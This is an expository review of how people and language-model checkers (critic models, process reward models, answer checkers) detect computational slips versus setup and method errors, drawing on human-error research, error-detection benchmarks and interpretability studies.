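# Detecting Computational Slips and Setup or Method Errors in Multi-Step Reasoning

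## Two kinds of error and what it means to catch them

Error detection in multi-step reasoning means judging whether a worked solution is correct and, if not, finding the step that went wrong. Teachers do this when they mark homework, and auditors do it when they check a client's spreadsheet. AI developers now give the same task to language models, partly because they hope to supervise systems whose work people will find hard to check unaided. A solution can fail because the solver computed a step wrongly, or because the solver set up the problem wrongly or chose the wrong method. How far the common claim that human and machine checkers catch wrong sums more readily than wrong approaches holds depends on the checker, the solutions, and how a study defines each kind of error and what it means to catch one.

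Consider a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price? The sale price is 80% of the original, so the original is 80 / 0.8 = 100 dollars. Now suppose one student writes 80 / 0.8 = 110. The plan is right and the division is wrong. Another student writes 80 × 1.2 = 96. Every sum in that solution is right, since 80 times 1.2 is indeed 96, but the student has added back 20% of the sale price when the shop took off 20% of the original price. (A $96 shirt would sell for $76.80.)

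The answer of 110 comes from a computational slip, in which the solver plans a step correctly but makes a mistake in the arithmetic, algebra or copying. The answer of 96 comes from a setup error, in which the solver translates the problem into the wrong quantities, conditions or equations. In a method error, the solver chooses or applies a formula, theorem or strategy that does not fit the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an example from a bedroom-painting problem. The solver needs the area of a doorway 3 feet wide and 7 feet high but writes 3 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 20, which is the perimeter. The true area is 21 square feet, so the wrong result looks plausible.

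Setup errors and method errors can overlap. A student who believes that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount has both mistranslated the problem and picked the wrong procedure. Whether a plan is unsound or just badly executed matters more for what checkers catch than whether an error is one of setup or method.

### Slips and mistakes

The distinction between these two kinds of error is older than language models. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted human errors by where they arise between an intention and its outcome. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, explains that in their scheme an error is a mistake if the plan is wrong, even if the person carries it out well, and a slip or a lapse if the plan is right but the execution is wrong. Norman reserved "slip" for errors in physical actions, such as typing the wrong number, and "lapse"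 for errors inside the head, usually failures of memory.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason gives medical examples. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake, which corresponds closely to a method error. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake. The closest equivalent in a mathematical solution would be a setup error that leaves out a condition.

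A computational slip, as defined above, also includes Norman's lapses. Panko had earlier classed 41% of the errors in 82 spreadsheets as "mechanical". When he went back and split that group, slips made up 19% of all errors and lapses 22%. Many of the lapses happened while people were reading a series of unit costs from the instructions. In the finished spreadsheet, a number that the builder forgot between reading and typing it looks much the same as one the builder misunderstood.

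Both definitions depend on what the solver meant to do, but a checker usually has only what the solver wrote. Panko describes an experiment in which two researchers independently classified the same 209 errors. They disagreed about one, in which three participants had added expenses to revenues to get income instead of subtracting them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and after discussion they settled on mechanical. Either reading is defensible, since a person who knows what income is can still hit the wrong key. A language model's intention is even harder to establish, so studies of models mostly classify an error by the text of the step.

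### How other categories line up

Li and colleagues offer a handy way of doing that. They define nine error types and place most of them by their position in an equation. A calculation error is on the right-hand side, where a correct expression is given the wrong result. Most of the other types are on the left, in a wrong number, operator or whole expression. In the shirt example, the error in 80 / 0.8 = 110 is to the right of the equals sign, and the error in 80 × 1.2 = 96 is to the left.

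The left-hand side contains a mix of errors, though. One of their types, the contradictory step, misquotes an earlier result, for example as 140 where a previous line had 120. This is a copying fault, and so a computational slip, but it is on the left. Miscounting Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday as two days is also on the left. Their operator error is ambiguous in the same way as the income example: they define it as the result of a misconception about operators, but generate examples by swapping one operator for another at random.

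Four other studies use their own categories. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before answering. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,595 solutions in science and logic. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted by hand the errors that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B made on 583 problems it got wrong. The table gives a rough translation of the main categories. Schemes for pupils' work, such as Newman's categories for word problems, need a similar translation.

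| Study | Mostly computational slips | Mostly setup or method errors | Could be either, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | calculation, counting, contradictory step | formula confusion, unit conversion, hallucination | operator, context value, missing step |
| Zheng and colleagues | none | conceptual | mathematical, logical, completeness |
| He and colleagues | calculation | understanding, strategy | reasoning, knowledge |
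| Sun and colleagues | computational | none | logical, factual, knowledge |
| Yoshida and colleagues | numerical calculation, algebraic misoperation, miscounting, transcription | inappropriate theorem, inappropriate strategy, misinterpreted conditions | incorrect implication, wrong choice of final answer, right formula with wrong values |

Some entries in the last column need explanation. Zheng and colleagues put incorrect calculations and incorrect formula applications into a single class of "mathematical errors", which therefore includes both slips and method errors. They thought sorting errors by type was intractable, so they did not ask their experts to do it. Sun and colleagues define a knowledge error as the use of false outside information. A misremembered formula leads to a method error, but if a solver puts a wrong atomic mass into the right equation, the plan is sound and the arithmetic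 may be too. Their factual errors are contradictions of the problem statement, which can come from misreading the problem or miscopying a figure.

The most confusing label is "logical error". Sun and colleagues apply it to any conclusion that does not follow from the available information, which covers both the student who wrote 96 and a student who set the problem up well but drew a bad inference halfway through. Yoshida and colleagues' broad class of "Logical and Reasoning Errors" has 230 entries. These include 77 inappropriately applied theorems and 18 poor choices of strategy, which are method errors. They also include 38 cases in which the model derived the candidate answers but picked the wrong one, and 14 in which it put the wrong values or correspondences into a suitable formula. Several of these look more like slips. The arithmetic class, meanwhile, excludes 37 transcription mistakes,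 in which the model reached the right conclusion but wrote down something else. Including them would raise its count from 135 to 172. Results for logical errors therefore can't be read as results for method errors, and those for calculation errors may leave out some slips.

### Who or what does the checking

A checker is any person, model or program that judges whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. The most familiar is a human marker, who reads the steps, often using a marking scheme that gives separate credit for method and accuracy. Human markers are fallible. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but even they hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers eventually gave them the reference solutions.

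A critic model is a general language model prompted to locate errors in a solution. A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained, usually on steps labelled right or wrong, to score each step of a solution. Many PRMs return only a number, so researchers must choose a cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong. Sun et al. chose the cut-off that worked best on 40 labelled solutions from each subject. He et al. flagged any section scoring more than one standard deviation below the average. A higher cut-off catches more errors but also flags more correct steps, so two studies can get different results from the same PRM.

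A simpler tool, the answer checker, compares only the final answer with a known correct one. It rejects both 96 and 110 without showing where either solution went wrong. It also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. If a third student read "20%" as "$20" and wrote 80 + 20 = 100, the checker would accept the solution. This is common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, their hardest source of competition problems.

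A calculator recomputes the expression the solver wrote and compares the result with the solver's answer. It catches 110, but it passes 80 × 1.2 = 96 and 80 + 20 = 100 because both equations are true.

### What counts as a catch

Li and colleagues separate four tasks: noticing that a solution contains an error, locating the first wrong step, naming the type of error, and correcting the solution. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to plant one error in each of a set of correct solutions, and tested several models, including GPT-4, on the four tasks. On grade-school problems, GPT-4 noticed an error in 93.0% of the solutions, located it in 84.3%, named its type in 51.6%, and produced the right answer in 88.3%. The share of right answers can exceed the share of errors located because a model can solve the problem from scratch without finding the error.

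Results from other models show that a high score on the first task may prove little. When Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, to find the incorrect step, it reported an error in 91.4% of the solutions but located the error correctly in 18.4%. Every solution in that set was wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100% on the first task.

Most recent studies therefore use first-error localisation, in which the checker must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. The task stops at the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. Suppose the shirt problem goes on to ask for the price of two shirts, and the student who found 110 writes 2 × 110 = 220. The multiplication and the reasoning are both right, but the result is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous and do not score them.

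To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a checker reads 200 solutions to problems like the one about the shirt. In 80 of them the first error is a computational slip, in 20 it is a setup error, and the other 100 are correct.

| First error in the solution | Solutions | Checker marks that step | Checker marks a correct step | Checker marks no step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational slip | 80 | 48 | 8 | 24 |
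| Setup error | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| None | 100 | – | 10 | 90 |

The checker flagged 70 of the 100 wrong solutions but located the first error in only 60. In the other 10, it marked a correct step that came before the error. Marking a correct step as wrong is a false alarm, and the checker also raised one in 10 of the 100 correct solutions, so 20 of the 200 solutions had a false alarm. Its miss rate, the share of wrong solutions in which it passed over the first error, is 30%. Passing over the first error counts as a miss even if the checker flags a later step.

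A low miss rate does not necessarily mean a checker is good, because a checker that wrongly flags an early step stops before it can miss the real error. Sun and colleagues report both kinds of failure. In solutions that contained an error, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed the first error 18.1% of the time and flagged an earlier, correct step 41.7% of the time, so it identified the right step in 40.2% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed more first errors (24.4%) but flagged an earlier, correct step less often (24.3%), so it identified the right step in 51.3% of cases.

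To put the two sides into one number, Zheng and colleagues take the accuracy on wrong solutions and the accuracy on correct ones and compute their harmonic mean, which they call F1. In the invented example those accuracies are 0.60 and 0.90, so

F1 = (2 × 0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72.

A checker that passes everything has accuracies of 0 and 1 and gets an F1 of 0.

Papers define F1 differently. It is usually the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the checker finds). Li and colleagues report F1 scores for a test in which half the solutions were correct, and LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.667 under the briefest prompt. If correct solutions count as the positives, a checker that passes every solution gets the same score, with a precision of one half and a recall of one. Li and colleagues note that the open models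 passed almost everything under that prompt. Under ProcessBench's definition of F1, passing every solution would score zero.

He and colleagues use a different version of F1. They ask models to find all the wrong sections of a long chain, compute an F1 for each chain and average the results. The best model they tested reached 40.8%, which is not comparable to a ProcessBench score. They also report F1 by type of error. For instance, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. This gap suggests that strategy errors are harder to detect, but a false alarm falls on a correct step, which has no error type, so the F1 for a single type depends on how the study assigns false alarms to types. Miss rates by type avoid this problem.

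### Shares are not rates

In the invented example, the checker located 48 of 80 slips and 12 of 20 setup errors, which is 60% of each. It is therefore no better at locating slips than setup errors, even though slips make up 80% of the errors it located. Slips make up that share because they were 80% of the errors in the solutions it checked. If it had located 15 of the 20 setup errors (75%), it would have been better at locating setup errors, but slips would still have made up 48 of the 63 errors it located.

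The mix of errors depends on which model wrote the solutions. He et al. found that calculation errors made up 17.9% of the errors in reasoning chains written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, and 3.1% of those in chains by DeepSeek-R1. The same checker would find far more calculation errors in the first set than in the second.

In a 1984 study by Allwood, reported by Panko, students solved mathematical problems while Allwood recorded which of their own errors they caught. They made 327 errors, about six in ten of which were execution errors such as wrong calculations. The students caught 83% of the execution errors, 48% of the errors in solution method, 25% of the higher-level mathematical errors and none of the skipped steps. By rough arithmetic, execution errors were about three quarters of all the errors caught, but only 29% of those left at the end. Skipped steps rose from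 9% of the errors made to 29% of those left. These shares depend partly on how many errors of each kind the students made, so only the detection rates bear directly on whether slips are easier to catch. The rates suggest that they are, at least for solvers checking their own work.

Counting caught errors by the type the checker assigns also distorts the results. Li and colleagues planted equal numbers of nine types of error and asked GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, to name them. Across several prompts on grade-school problems, it labelled 890 errors as calculation errors, but only 119 were, so a count based on its labels would overstate how many calculation errors it caught. Operator errors and skipped steps were among the types it most often mislabelled this way.

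The frequency of an error does not predict how often a checker will miss it. In the solutions that Sun and colleagues collected, logical errors made up 65.1% of first errors, knowledge errors 12.1% and computational errors 8.8%. The four best PRMs missed knowledge errors most often, at 67.2% on average, compared with 54.7% for computational errors. On essentially the same solutions, the four best critic models missed computational errors most often, at 36.3%, compared with 28.9% for knowledge errors.

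## Why a wrong method can be harder to see than a wrong sum, and when the reverse holds

In Sun and colleagues' tests on science and logic problems, the PRMs and the critic models had opposite weaknesses, so no single explanation can fit every checker. Several features of checking would make setup and method errors harder to catch than slips, while others, which apply mainly to language models, would make slips harder to catch. Each would have a measurable effect, usually a change in the miss rate for only one kind of error.

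### Where the evidence is

A checker who has never seen the shirt problem can reject 80 / 0.8 = 110 by redoing the division and getting 100. To reject 80 × 1.2 = 96, the checker has to go back to the problem and see which price the 20% refers to. If this is why setup errors are harder to see, hiding the problem statement should leave the miss rate for slips about the same and push the miss rate for setup errors towards 100%. Putting more text between the problem and the faulty step should have a similar but weaker effect.

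Slips and errors visible in a single line are not exactly the same group. A solver who misreads the price as $60 and writes 60 / 0.8 = 75 has made a copying slip, but a checker can't detect it from that line alone. Expanding (a + b)² as a² + b² is a method error because it uses an invalid rule, and anyone who knows algebra can see it without the problem. A study that compares slips with method errors may therefore be partly measuring how much the checker has to read to find the error.

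A wrong setup is also hard to see because the later steps are consistent with it. Suppose the student who found 96 then calculates the saving, 96 − 80 = 16, and the full price of three shirts, 3 × 96 = 288. Both steps follow from what came before, so a checker that compares each step only with earlier steps would find no fault in the solution.

Some wrong setups give impossible answers. If the student takes off another 20% and writes 80 × 0.8 = 64, the "original" price is lower than the sale price, and most readers would notice. Other setup errors produce a negative length or a probability above 1. Checkers should catch these errors more often than setup errors that give a believable number, even when the setups are equally wrong. The steps after a computational slip can also be consistent with it, but a checker can still find the slip by recomputing the line where it happened.

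Putting the answer back into the problem can catch both kinds of error. Twenty per cent off $96 is $76.80, and 20% off $110 is $88, so neither answer gives the $80 sale price in the problem. The checker doesn't need to know the right method, but does need the problem statement, and the check works only when the answer can be put back into the problem.

### What the checker knows

Suppose a solver finds the volume of a cone with radius 3 and height 4 by writing ½ × π × 3² × 4 ≈ 56.5. The multiplication is right, but the formula should start with ⅓, which gives about 37.7. A checker who doesn't remember the formula and can't derive it has no reason to object. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, giving checkers a formula sheet should help them catch more method errors but make little difference to how many slips they catch.

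Omissions are even harder to notice, because the page contains no wrong formula to look up. Reason's junior doctor may calculate the standard dose correctly, and only a reader who already knows that kidney patients need a different dose will notice the missing adjustment.

Spotting a slip also takes knowledge when the computation is advanced. Few people can tell at a glance whether a solver has evaluated a difficult integral correctly. For readers without specialist knowledge, method errors should therefore be hardest to spot, compared with slips, when the arithmetic is elementary and the subject is specialised, as in drug dosing or accounting.

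### When solver and checker share a misconception

A checker with all the relevant training can still make the solver's mistake. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes "recurrent error traps", situations that keep producing the same kind of error in different people. The shirt problem is probably one of them, because adding back 20% comes so naturally.

Suppose 100 solutions all fall into a trap like this, and a checker solves each problem afresh and objects whenever its answer differs from the solver's. If the checker adopts the same wrong method with probability 0.4, it will agree with about 40 of the wrong solutions, a miss rate of 40%. With a second checker, a solution is rejected if either one objects. If the two fall into the trap independently, both do so with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the miss rate drops to 16%. If the second checker has the same misconception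 as the first, it goes wrong on the same 40 solutions and the miss rate stays at 40%.

Most pairs of checkers will be somewhere in between. If each misses an error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.4, this gives 16% when ρ is 0, 28% when ρ is 0.5 and 40% when ρ is 1.

Two runs of the same model aren't independent checks in this sense, even if the model samples its reasoning afresh each time. Suppose the model misses the error 70% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average miss rate is still 40%, but two runs will both miss (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 25% of the errors, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Five runs would all miss 8.4% of the errors, compared with 1% for five independent checkers that each have a 40% miss rate.

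Two solvers rarely get the same wrong sum by chance. Suppose a checker who redoes the division gets it wrong 5% of the time, and that its wrong results are spread evenly over ten numbers, one of which is 110. It will agree with the solver's wrong answer of 110 only 0.5% of the time. If it gets a different wrong number, it still objects to 110, though for a bad reason. Real slips are less evenly spread, since forgetting to carry a digit is more common than writing a random one. But even if all the checker's slips came out as 110, it would miss only 5% of such errors. Its slips would also cause false alarms on 5% of correct solutions.

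If shared misconceptions matter, a checker should do worst on problems where it makes the same error itself. Researchers can test this by having the checker solve the problems separately. They could also compare checkers who solve a problem before reading the solution with checkers who read the solution first, since someone who has just read "80 × 1.2" may be more likely to use the same method. In a study by He and colleagues, models critiqued their own reasoning less well than other models' reasoning. Shared misconceptions would produce this result, but it could have other causes.

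### Noticing one's own errors

Solvers who reread their own work bring the same misconceptions to the check, because they compare the solution with the plan that produced it. In James Reason's account of error detection, people notice a slip because the result departs from what they intended, but a wrong intention gives no such signal because the action matches it. The student who wrote 110 could catch the slip by redoing the intended division of 80 by 0.8, but the student who wrote 96 meant to add 20% to 80, and redoing that would give 96 again.

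*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes Reason's 1990 prediction that people find their slips and lapses quickly but often need an outside source or agent to reveal a mistake. In his 2013 book *A Life in Error*, as quoted in *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), Reason calls mistakes "much harder to detect" and adds that they can go unnoticed for long periods. Even after someone finds a mistake, people may disagree about whether it was one, because the ideal plan isn't always clear. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a setup is usually right or wrong, than in medicine or management.

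*Detection of Everyday Errors*, which draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, describes three ways people discovered their errors: they noticed something about the action itself, they noticed its outcome, or something in the world stopped them from continuing. Only the first depends on comparing an action with the intention behind it. The other two can reveal a wrong plan, as long as the solver had some expectation about the result, as with the $64 shirt. Allwood's students showed the same difference when they solved statistics problems. According to Alexander's summary, they found most of their execution errors by suddenly noticing them, but found method errors about as often by becoming suspicious of a result.

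Alexander tested Reason's prediction on incident reports that pilots had sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Slips were relatively rare in the reports, and she suggests that pilots had usually corrected them before they became worth reporting. Lapses and mistakes were more common, and in most cases air traffic control caught them rather than the pilots. These findings give the prediction only limited support, because the reports can't show whether pilots caught most of their slips, made few, or made many that didn't matter. Many of the mistakes also came from misunderstandings between pilots and controllers about clearances, which controllers are unusually well placed to notice.

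Reason's account describes people checking their own work, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to checking someone else's. An outside checker didn't form the solver's plan, and may notice that it conflicts with their own. A second person should therefore help more with mistakes than with slips, unless they share the misconception. The account doesn't directly apply to a PRM, which scores the text of a step without having planned it.

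### Why language models may find sums harder

In the line 347 × 28 = 9,816, the correct product is 9,716. The wrong answer has the right length, first digit and last digit, so a checker that doesn't multiply could easily miss the error. A wrong method often comes with an explanation in words, such as "to undo a 20% discount, add 20%". Textbooks and websites warn against exactly this mistake, so a model trained on such text could flag the sentence without working anything out, but its training text is unlikely to contain much about 347 × 28. If so, critic models should miss more slips than method errors, at least when they give a verdict without recomputing. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that calculation errors were the hardest of their nine types for models.

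Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked for the reason inside four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). The problems only required adding two single-digit numbers. Each prompt contained a short word problem, an equation, a final answer and the beginning of a verdict for the model to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In some prompts only the equation was wrong (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples). In others only the final answer was wrong, and in a third set both contained the same wrong number (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples).

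When asked to complete the equation, all four models gave the right result every time. But they mostly failed to reject a wrong result when the final answer repeated it. The table shows the share of prompt pairs in which a model both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one, averaged over eight wordings of the problem.

| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in the equation and the answer |
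|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Guessing between the two verdicts at random would get 25% of the pairs right, and accepting everything would get none. Three of the four models scored below 25% when the wrong number was in both places. The mathematics model scored lowest in this case, though it was nearly perfect when the two numbers disagreed.

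To find out how the models reached their verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching. In full patching, researchers run a model on two nearly identical prompts, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Edge attribution patching estimates the size of that change for every connection in the model at once, which is faster but less exact. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' preference for one verdict over the other.

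Several of these connections led to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers identified "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, which give high attention scores when the digits of the equation's result match those of the final answer. They copied the attention scores of six such heads from a prompt where only the equation was wrong into a prompt where both numbers were wrong, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B became much better at rejecting the error. But they had multiplied the scores by 3.1, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict and is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in normal use.

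The models seem to compute the correct sum too late to use it. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can draw only on what the lower ones have produced. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct sum from a model's internal activity. In most of the models it succeeded only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had run. When the researchers added activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, they reported that its accuracy on the repeated errors improved by around 81%. Two of the other three models also improved significantly. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which the probe did well in the middle layers, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors. That fits the explanation, though it is only one model out of four.

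These experiments explain how a model can accept a slip that it would not have made. They don't show that slips are harder to catch than method errors, because the prompts contained no method errors. A check for matching numbers would also accept the shirt solution that ends in 96, since its numbers match. For slips to be harder to catch, wrong methods must also be detectable from their wording, which Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test.

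Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found more evidence that models have information about sums that they fail to use. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions and trained probes to read the first digit of the sum from the model's internal activity just before it answered. The probes recovered both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model was wrong in half the cases. Comparing the two digits predicted whether the model's digit would be right, with over 90% accuracy in most versions of the test.

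The probes might have learned to add the numbers themselves. However, the researchers found that probes could decode the two numbers from an early layer but could decode the correct sum only from much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to produce the sum from the early layer. The researchers cautiously concluded that the model holds partial and noisy information about the correct result.

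The same approach worked on word problems that needed only addition, where it identified wrong steps with 80–90% accuracy. But when Sun, Stolfo and Sachan had the model redo the steps the probes flagged, it corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones. They also studied a model's own sums as it produced them, which is a different task from judging a finished solution.

It is unclear how far this applies to models that reason at length before answering. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that training on mathematics with room for reasoning made some attention heads critical that had barely mattered in the original model. Such a model may check sums with components that the smaller models lacked. It can also write out 5 + 8 = 13 before giving its verdict, which makes the correct sum part of the text and available from the first layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues achieved roughly the same effect by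 adding activity from layer 22 to layer 1.

Even a reasoning model may do part of its checking by matching numbers. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examines a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When the model reached the target, 33 of its 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the puzzle statement, and disabling heads of this type could stop the model from verifying its answer. Matching numbers is the right check in Countdown because the puzzle gives the result in advance, which most problems don't do.

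### Predictions about tools, time and knowledge

The explanations disagree most clearly about what would help a checker. The table gives the change that each one predicts.

| Explanation | Calculator | More reasoning time | More domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem statement reveals a setup error | Fewer missed slips, same setup errors | Fewer missed setup errors if the checker goes back to the problem | Little change |
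| Valid steps after a wrong setup don't contradict it | Confirms every later step | Helps if the checker tests the answer against the problem | Helps if the result is unusual for the subject |
| The checker can't recognise a wrong formula | No change for method errors | Little change unless the checker can derive the formula | Fewer missed method errors |
| Solver and checker share a misconception, or are the same person | No change for method errors | Little change | Helps only if it corrects the misconception |
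| The model judges a sum by how it looks | Far fewer missed slips | Fewer missed slips if the model recomputes | No change |
| Wrong methods stand out in words | No change for method errors | Little change | Fewer missed method errors, mainly in well-documented subjects |

Giving a checker a calculator should reduce missed slips under every explanation, so finding that it does wouldn't favour any of them. The useful measurement is the gap between the rates of missed slips and missed method errors before the checker has a calculator. If critic models miss more slips than method errors because they don't recompute, a calculator should remove or reverse that gap. If a checker was already better at catching slips, a calculator should widen the gap.

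Better arithmetic reduces the number of slips but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 of 220 long-arithmetic problems correctly. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, so a checker would have had to redo the sums to find them. A small model with the paper's exact-arithmetic method got all 220 right. But a version that could use the method during a conversation scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on new grade-school word problems. The extra training may have caused the drop, but exact arithmetic did not make up for it.

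The effect of extra reasoning time depends on how the checker uses it. A model that recomputes each line should improve first on slips, while one that rereads the problem or solves it a second way should improve on setup errors. Longer reasoning from the same misconception should help very little, and a checker that reaches the same wrong answer twice may become more confident in it. A study would need to report miss rates for each kind of error at several lengths of reasoning to separate these cases, since an overall score could rise by the same amount in any of them.

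Domain knowledge should help most in catching setup and method errors. To test this, a researcher could give two groups of checkers the same dose calculations but give only one group the rule for adjusting doses for kidney patients. Both groups should miss about the same number of wrong multiplications. If the informed group catches far more of the unadjusted doses, missing knowledge was the obstacle. If it doesn't, the checkers probably knew the rule already, or had it in front of them but didn't go back to the patient's details to see whether it applied.

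## Experiments on people checking calculations, spreadsheets and proofs

In most experiments that give a detection rate for each kind of error, people catch slips more often than wrong setups and methods. The gap was 35 percentage points when students solved statistics problems, but close to zero in part of a similar experiment with a database. Its size depends largely on whether people are checking their own work or someone else's, and on how soon a wrong plan leads to a result that looks wrong.

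### Solvers checking their own work

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They also instructed ten people, after each substep, to check the previous one in various ways. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors while solving the problems, and about half of these were computational. This doesn't show that computational errors were easier to catch, because it is a share of the detected errors rather than the detection rate for computational errors.

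People most often noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. In a hypothetical example, a student could get a standard deviation of 400 for marks out of 100 by misplacing a decimal point (a slip) or by calculating the variance instead (a wrong method). Small errors of either kind don't produce extreme values, so this cue separates large errors from small ones better than it separates slips from wrong methods.

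Participants found other errors spontaneously, or because they disliked something about the solution besides its numerical value. They found errors by repeating a solution only when the experimenters had told them to check. The checking instructions led participants to eliminate nine errors, but participants often followed the instructions in a routine way. We may therefore learn little from experiments on unprompted checking about how well people would do if they carefully recomputed every line.

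Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. The detection rates given earlier, 83% for execution errors and 48% for errors in solution method, are based on the 327 errors they made. Alexander gives higher rates of 87% and 52%, and an overall rate of 69%. The lower rates may count only errors that the students also corrected, but the gap between the two types of error is 35 points in both sets of figures.

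By Alexander's breakdown, about 203 of the errors were execution errors and about 69 were method errors. Only about 16 were higher-level mathematical errors, so the 25% detection rate for that group is based on about four detected errors. The table shows how the students found execution and method errors.

| How the student found the error | Execution errors | Solution-method errors |
|---|---|---|
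| Suddenly noticed a real or suspected error | 64% | 23% |
| Became suspicious of a strange result | 22% | 26% |
| Made a routine check without any suspicion | 2% | 5% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than the overall rates.) Most of the gap comes from the first row, which fits James Reason's idea that people notice a slip because it departs from what they meant to do. But sudden noticing can't explain the whole gap. An error that someone has already noticed can't later arouse suspicion, so the other two routes should be compared using only the errors that the students didn't suddenly notice. By those routes, the students found about two thirds of the remaining execution errors and 40% of the remaining method errors.

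Routine checks found few errors of either kind, perhaps because the students rarely did such checks. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) points out that these checks often found errors the other two methods had missed, and suggests that spreadsheet builders check every formula as soon as they enter it.

Sixteen people is a small sample, even though they made about 20 errors each. A student who misunderstands a statistical test may make the same method error several times, so the 327 errors provide less information than 327 independent observations would. Software would do much of the arithmetic today, which would reduce the number of execution errors but wouldn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier or harder to notice.

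A later experiment found a less consistent gap. In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while they located and combined items in a database. Alexander reports that the participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 (86%). In one condition, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record. The table gives the share of each type of error that participants failed to detect.

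| Condition | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Different item, same record | 5% | 6% | 32% |

In both conditions, people missed rule-based mistakes, the closest match for method errors, about as often as they missed slips. Only knowledge-based mistakes were harder to detect, mainly in the second condition.

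Rizzo and colleagues suggested that people working out an unfamiliar plan have less attention left for monitoring how they carry it out, and so miss more slips. The database may also have made mistakes easier to notice, because a user who searches in the wrong way may get an unexpected result immediately. A student who chooses the wrong statistical test, by contrast, may get a believable number. In line with this, people found 57% of their knowledge-based mistakes in the first condition by becoming suspicious of a result, compared with 4% of their slips and lapses.

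### Errors at work and in daily life

The widest gap in detection rates between the two kinds of error comes from David Woods's 1984 analysis of how nuclear control-room crews handled simulated emergencies. According to James Reason's *Human Error* (1990), the crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their errors in diagnosing the state of the plant. The diagnostic errors were discovered only when someone from outside the crew stepped in.

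Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe how a crew handling an emergency can keep to a wrong diagnosis. The crew's first assessment usually fits the partial evidence available at the time. As the emergency develops, new evidence conflicts with it, but the crew overlooks, discounts or reinterprets that evidence. Woods and Cook call this fixation and distinguish it from simple lack of knowledge, because a fixated crew has had opportunities to revise its view. The operators at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, seem to have behaved this way.

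A wrong diagnosis resembles a setup error because every later action can follow sensibly from it. But a student's setup error is wrong from the start, and the problem statement doesn't change during the work. The crews probably missed some of their errors because they failed to keep up with events, so their zero detection rate is a poor guide to how often people miss setup errors in written solutions.

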